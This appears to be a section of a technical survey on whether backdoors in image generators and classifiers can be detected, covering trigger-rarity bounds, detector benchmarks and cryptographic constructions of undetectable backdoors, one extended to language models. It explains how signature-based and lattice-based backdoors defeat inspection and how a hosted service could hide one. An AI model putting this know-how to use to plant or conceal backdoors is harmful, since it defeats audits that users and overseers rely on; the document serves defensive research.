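| A single word has an unusually strong effect | NaviT2I | The semantic attack |
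| Triggered noise has an unusual histogram | DisDet | A trigger by Sui and colleagues that scores below the average for clean noise |
| The search finds a pattern that activates the backdoor | Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse, PureDiffusion | Difficult trigger images, which caused many misses for Elijah and TERD and some for PureDiffusion |
| Poisoning changes the size of an adapter's weights more than chance does | Tests based on norms | Lelle's adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B |
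| Clean reference examples resemble what the detector will encounter | Every method with a threshold set from clean examples | NaviT2I on public adapters, where it flagged 26% of harmless ones |

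## Are there backdoors that no such test can find?

The failures so far came from particular assumptions, and a better test might avoid them. Other limits apply to whole classes of test, however well designed. The simplest is that a trigger rarely turns up by chance.

### Waiting for a trigger to turn up

Suppose a defender generates images from ordinary inputs, each of which has a probability p of activating the backdoor. If the model otherwise behaves exactly like a clean one, the images contain no evidence until an input happens to hit the trigger. The chance of at least one hit in n samples is

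1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If p is one in a million, 1,000 images give the defender at most a 0.1% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3 million images, which would occupy one graphics card for 139 days at four seconds per image.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a more general version for poisoned training data. A share γ of the N training examples comes from the attacker's distribution, and a detector has to decide whether anyone has poisoned the data. Even a detector that knows the clean and the poisoned distributions exactly has an error probability of at least

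½ − (γN/2) · TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and is at most 1. The same argument applies to generated images, with p in place of γ and n in place of N. For 1,000 images and a p of one in a million, the error probability is at least 0.4995, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

For some triggers, p is far smaller. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) studies backdoors in older image generators, mainly generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. In its numerical example, the list has 128 numbers, and the backdoor affects the output only when all of them are positive. Each number is positive half the time, so p is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A computer generating a billion images per second would take about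 10²² years on average to produce one abnormal image.

The input noise of a diffusion model is usually much larger. For the blended trigger in the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation, a standard bound on the chi-squared distribution shows that clean noise has a less than 10⁻²⁴⁰ chance of having such a low sum of squares. However, a backdoor may also respond to less extreme arrays.

Rawat and colleagues also prove that p often can't be exactly zero. If a generator is continuous, inputs close to the trigger produce images close to the target. Ordinary sampling therefore has some chance of producing an abnormal image, as long as the trigger lies within the range of ordinary inputs and the target differs clearly from ordinary images. The theorem doesn't give the size of this chance.

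In experiments, the target often leaked too little into a backdoored generator's ordinary outputs to matter. A million images from each CIFAR-10 generator were compared with the target, a cartoon devil's face. The smallest squared distance was 1,078 for both a clean generator and one with a backdoor in added hidden units, although that backdoor's trigger produced the target with an error of only 0.003. Another attack, BAAAN, leaked more, with a smallest distance of 337.

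This defender knew what the target looked like. A defender who doesn't know can use a hit only if someone recognises it as one. Suppose the trigger makes the model draw a cat instead of a dog, and a clean model draws the wrong animal once in 1,000 images. Three million images would contain about 3,000 ordinary mistakes and three produced by the trigger.

### When the difference itself is small

The counting argument assumes that triggered behaviour is rare. A backdoor can also be hard to detect because its behaviour differs little from a clean model's. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) analyse this case for image classifiers in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*. They describe a task as a joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and define the "backdoor distance" as the most that the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 can differ between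 the clean and the backdoored task. Dividing this distance by the probability of the inputs the attacker wants to affect gives a number, α, that can be used to compare attacks.

They then consider Hotelling's two-sample test, which checks whether two groups of vectors have different means. Here the vectors are internal features from a clean and a backdoored model, with n₁ samples from one and n₂ from the other. The test statistic satisfies

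T² ≤ λ · (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) · α²

where λ is large when the features naturally vary little in some direction. With λ = 2 and 100 samples from each model, the ceiling is 16 if α is 0.4 and 4 if α is 0.2. Halving α thus means the defender needs four times as many samples to get the same ceiling.

The bound assumes large samples, a particular poisoning rate, and Gaussian features with the same covariance in both models. It can't hold for every sample, because it is zero when α is zero, while two samples from the same distribution always differ a little by chance. It is better read as a limit on the part of the statistic that the backdoor causes. It covers only differences in means, so it does not limit a test for a change in spread, such as DisDet.

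The experiments give the idea some support. Tang and colleagues trained 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored classifiers and ran six detectors on them. The table shows how well the detectors did on CIFAR-10, where guessing whether a classifier was backdoored would be right 50% of the time. The distance, α, is on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Attack | Distance | Accuracy of the worst detector | Accuracy of the best detector |
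|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a small visible pattern | 0.98 | 98% | 100% |
| SIG, faint waves | 0.99 | 62% | 100% |
| CB, a mixture of two ordinary images | 1.00 | 57% | 100% |
| IAB, a different trigger for each image | 1.00 | 53% | 98% |
| WB, trained to imitate clean internal features | 0.67 | 60% | 86% |
| TSA, designed to have a small distance | 0.37 | 49% | 63% |

The best detector did worst on the two attacks with the smallest distances. A large distance did not help a detector that checked for the wrong thing. One of the six detectors was right only 53% of the time against IAB, despite its large distance.

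### No detector for every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues also show that, if the number of possible training examples is infinite, no single detector can work against all backdoors without information about the attacker. Even if a detector is given the training data and the exact clean distribution, there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the attacker's examples must differ greatly from the clean ones.

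With a finite number of possible examples, the detector needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size, so the training set would need more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ examples. (The exception is when clean and poisoned examples never overlap at all.)

This is a worst case over all possible distributions, including ones that look nothing like photographs. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not. Jiang and colleagues, for example, assume that the target is a recognisable picture.

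### A signature as the trigger

All these bounds apply to defenders who analyse the samples they are given. Searching for a trigger can be much faster than waiting for one to appear. TokenScanner tries every word in the vocabulary, and Rawat and colleagues used a GAN's weights to search for an input that reproduced a known target. On CIFAR-10, their search came very close to the target for three of four attacks. It failed for the fourth, which adds hidden units, but that attack leaves a visible block pattern in the weights.

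Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that cryptography can also defeat the search. They use digital signatures, which let software companies prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly forge one, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages.

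Their backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and checks whether another part is a valid signature for it. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the attacker's choice. Otherwise, as for practically every input, it gives its normal answer. Finding an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would therefore amount to forging a signature. This is infeasible even for someone who can read the weights, so trigger recovery would fail on such a model.

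A reader of the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of undetectability. Both compare the models that an honest training procedure produces with those that the attacker's procedure produces. A tester's advantage is

|P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)|

A tester's advantage is the difference between the fraction of backdoored models it flags and the fraction of honest models it flags. If it flags 50.1% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones, its advantage is 0.001. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any power of the key length.

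- Black-box undetectability applies to testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The signature construction achieves it for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.
- White-box undetectability applies to testers who have the complete model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training leaves alone. The attacker manipulates nothing but the random numbers.

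One of the white-box proofs assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which here means distinguishing pure Gaussian noise from noise with slightly more variance along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

The white-box backdoors are also weaker because their trigger is a fixed pattern added to the input. Anyone who sees the pattern once can reuse it, whereas a signature for one input does not work for another. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the lattice version, an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even better than the attacker's trigger does.

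### Hiding the backdoor in the weights of larger networks

Later work extends white-box undetectability to deeper networks, but only under special conditions. The method in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) works with any training method, but the supplier must obfuscate every finished model, including those without a backdoor. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. A company might legitimately obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets, but this would also hide any code that checks for a backdoor's trigger.

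The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their version for language models also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text, because words have no spare decimal places to store a signature. The guarantee disappears if honest suppliers publish readable weights, as they do for Stable Diffusion, because an obfuscated model would then stand out.

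In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint, sparse signal to the final layers of ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and cover it with Gaussian noise. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient tester can distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added. A defender who has the original file would see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change included a backdoor.

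The backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. But accuracy on clean images was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower than the original's. According to the theory, the noisy copy should classify images just as the original does, so the drop would be a clue for a defender who knew the original's accuracy. Under the theorem, a tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers grow wider, but the theorem doesn't establish how small it is for a real network.

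Bogdanov and colleagues go further and limit testers with unlimited computing power. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which reduces n input values to m and never changes during training;
- the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

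The attacker chooses the random matrix together with a secret pattern z, so that adding z to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. If the first layer reduces n values to m, a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 values to 100, that is about 0.1. Unlimited computing power doesn't help because honest random matrices also have such patterns. A tester who found one by trying every possibility would still not know whether someone had planted it.

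Only the attacker can find such a pattern in a reasonable time, assuming that lattice problems are hard. In the same example, the attacker can bring two outputs around 10²⁷ times closer together than an outsider can. This figure does not account for those factors or for the distortion in the later layers. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, a network gave an altered picture of an ankle boot almost the same internal description as the original.

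| Result | What the tester has | Networks covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The weights | Networks that every supplier obfuscates | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
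| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights | Pre-trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the attacker's advantage |

### How much of this applies to diffusion models?

The counting argument applies to diffusion models without changes, because it depends only on how often the backdoor acts, but none of the theorems in the table covers a diffusion model.

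The signature result probably extends to hosted image services. Its proof depends on signatures being hard to forge, which is true whether a valid signature triggers a false label or a chosen picture. A dishonest company could run a signature check in front of its image generator. Rawat and colleagues similarly point out that a GAN that switches to a separate network when it receives the trigger passes every test of its outputs, although the switch is obvious to anyone who can inspect the model. A customer who can only submit prompts and look at pictures therefore cannot prove that a service is free of backdoors.

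The extension is less certain for a downloaded model. The user expects a standard architecture, so extra layers for checking signatures would be conspicuous. A diffusion model also runs the same network many times, and only the first run receives the original noise. A signature in that noise would have to influence the later steps even though the first step had altered the array. The attacker could instead put the signature in the prompt, which is available at every step, but it would appear as a long string of random characters unless the attacker could disguise it.

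No one knows whether it is possible to build a white-box undetectable backdoor for a trained diffusion model. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues need random weights that training never changes, but training normally adjusts every layer of a diffusion model. The method of Choudhary and colleagues starts from trained weights, but its proof covers fully connected layers that output a class. Even a direct equivalent of the pattern Bogdanov and colleagues found would give the attacker two very different inputs that produce nearly the same picture, not an input that produces a picture of the attacker's choice.

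The backdoors that researchers have put into diffusion models have no such proof. They often change the model's behaviour on clean inputs too, as in the drift that Chen and Zhu measured near Rickrolling's target. Even IBA and the semantic attack, which defeat several detectors, leave signals that other detectors pick up, so they are not undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

### When someone uses the trigger

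All these definitions of undetectability assume the tester doesn't have the trigger. But an attacker who wants to benefit from a backdoor has to use it eventually, and a filter that checks each picture then has both the triggered input and its result. If the prompt is for a dog and the picture shows a cat, no cryptographic assumption prevents the filter from detecting the mismatch. The filter will miss the backdoor only if the target looks like a normal output for the prompt.

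Filters such as UFID and BlackMirror, which repeat the test with altered inputs, would have more trouble because changing a single character usually invalidates a signature.

The same fragility can protect a defender who hasn't detected the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running a classifier on several noisy copies of each input and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger, the backdoor has little effect. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the trigger more robust, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. In an image generator, replacing the initial noise still removes any trigger in that noise, however well hidden. Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training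 method, leaves it unchanged.

A defender who catches one signed input can't use it to create others, but can submit it again to demonstrate the backdoor to someone else if the model still responds in the same way.
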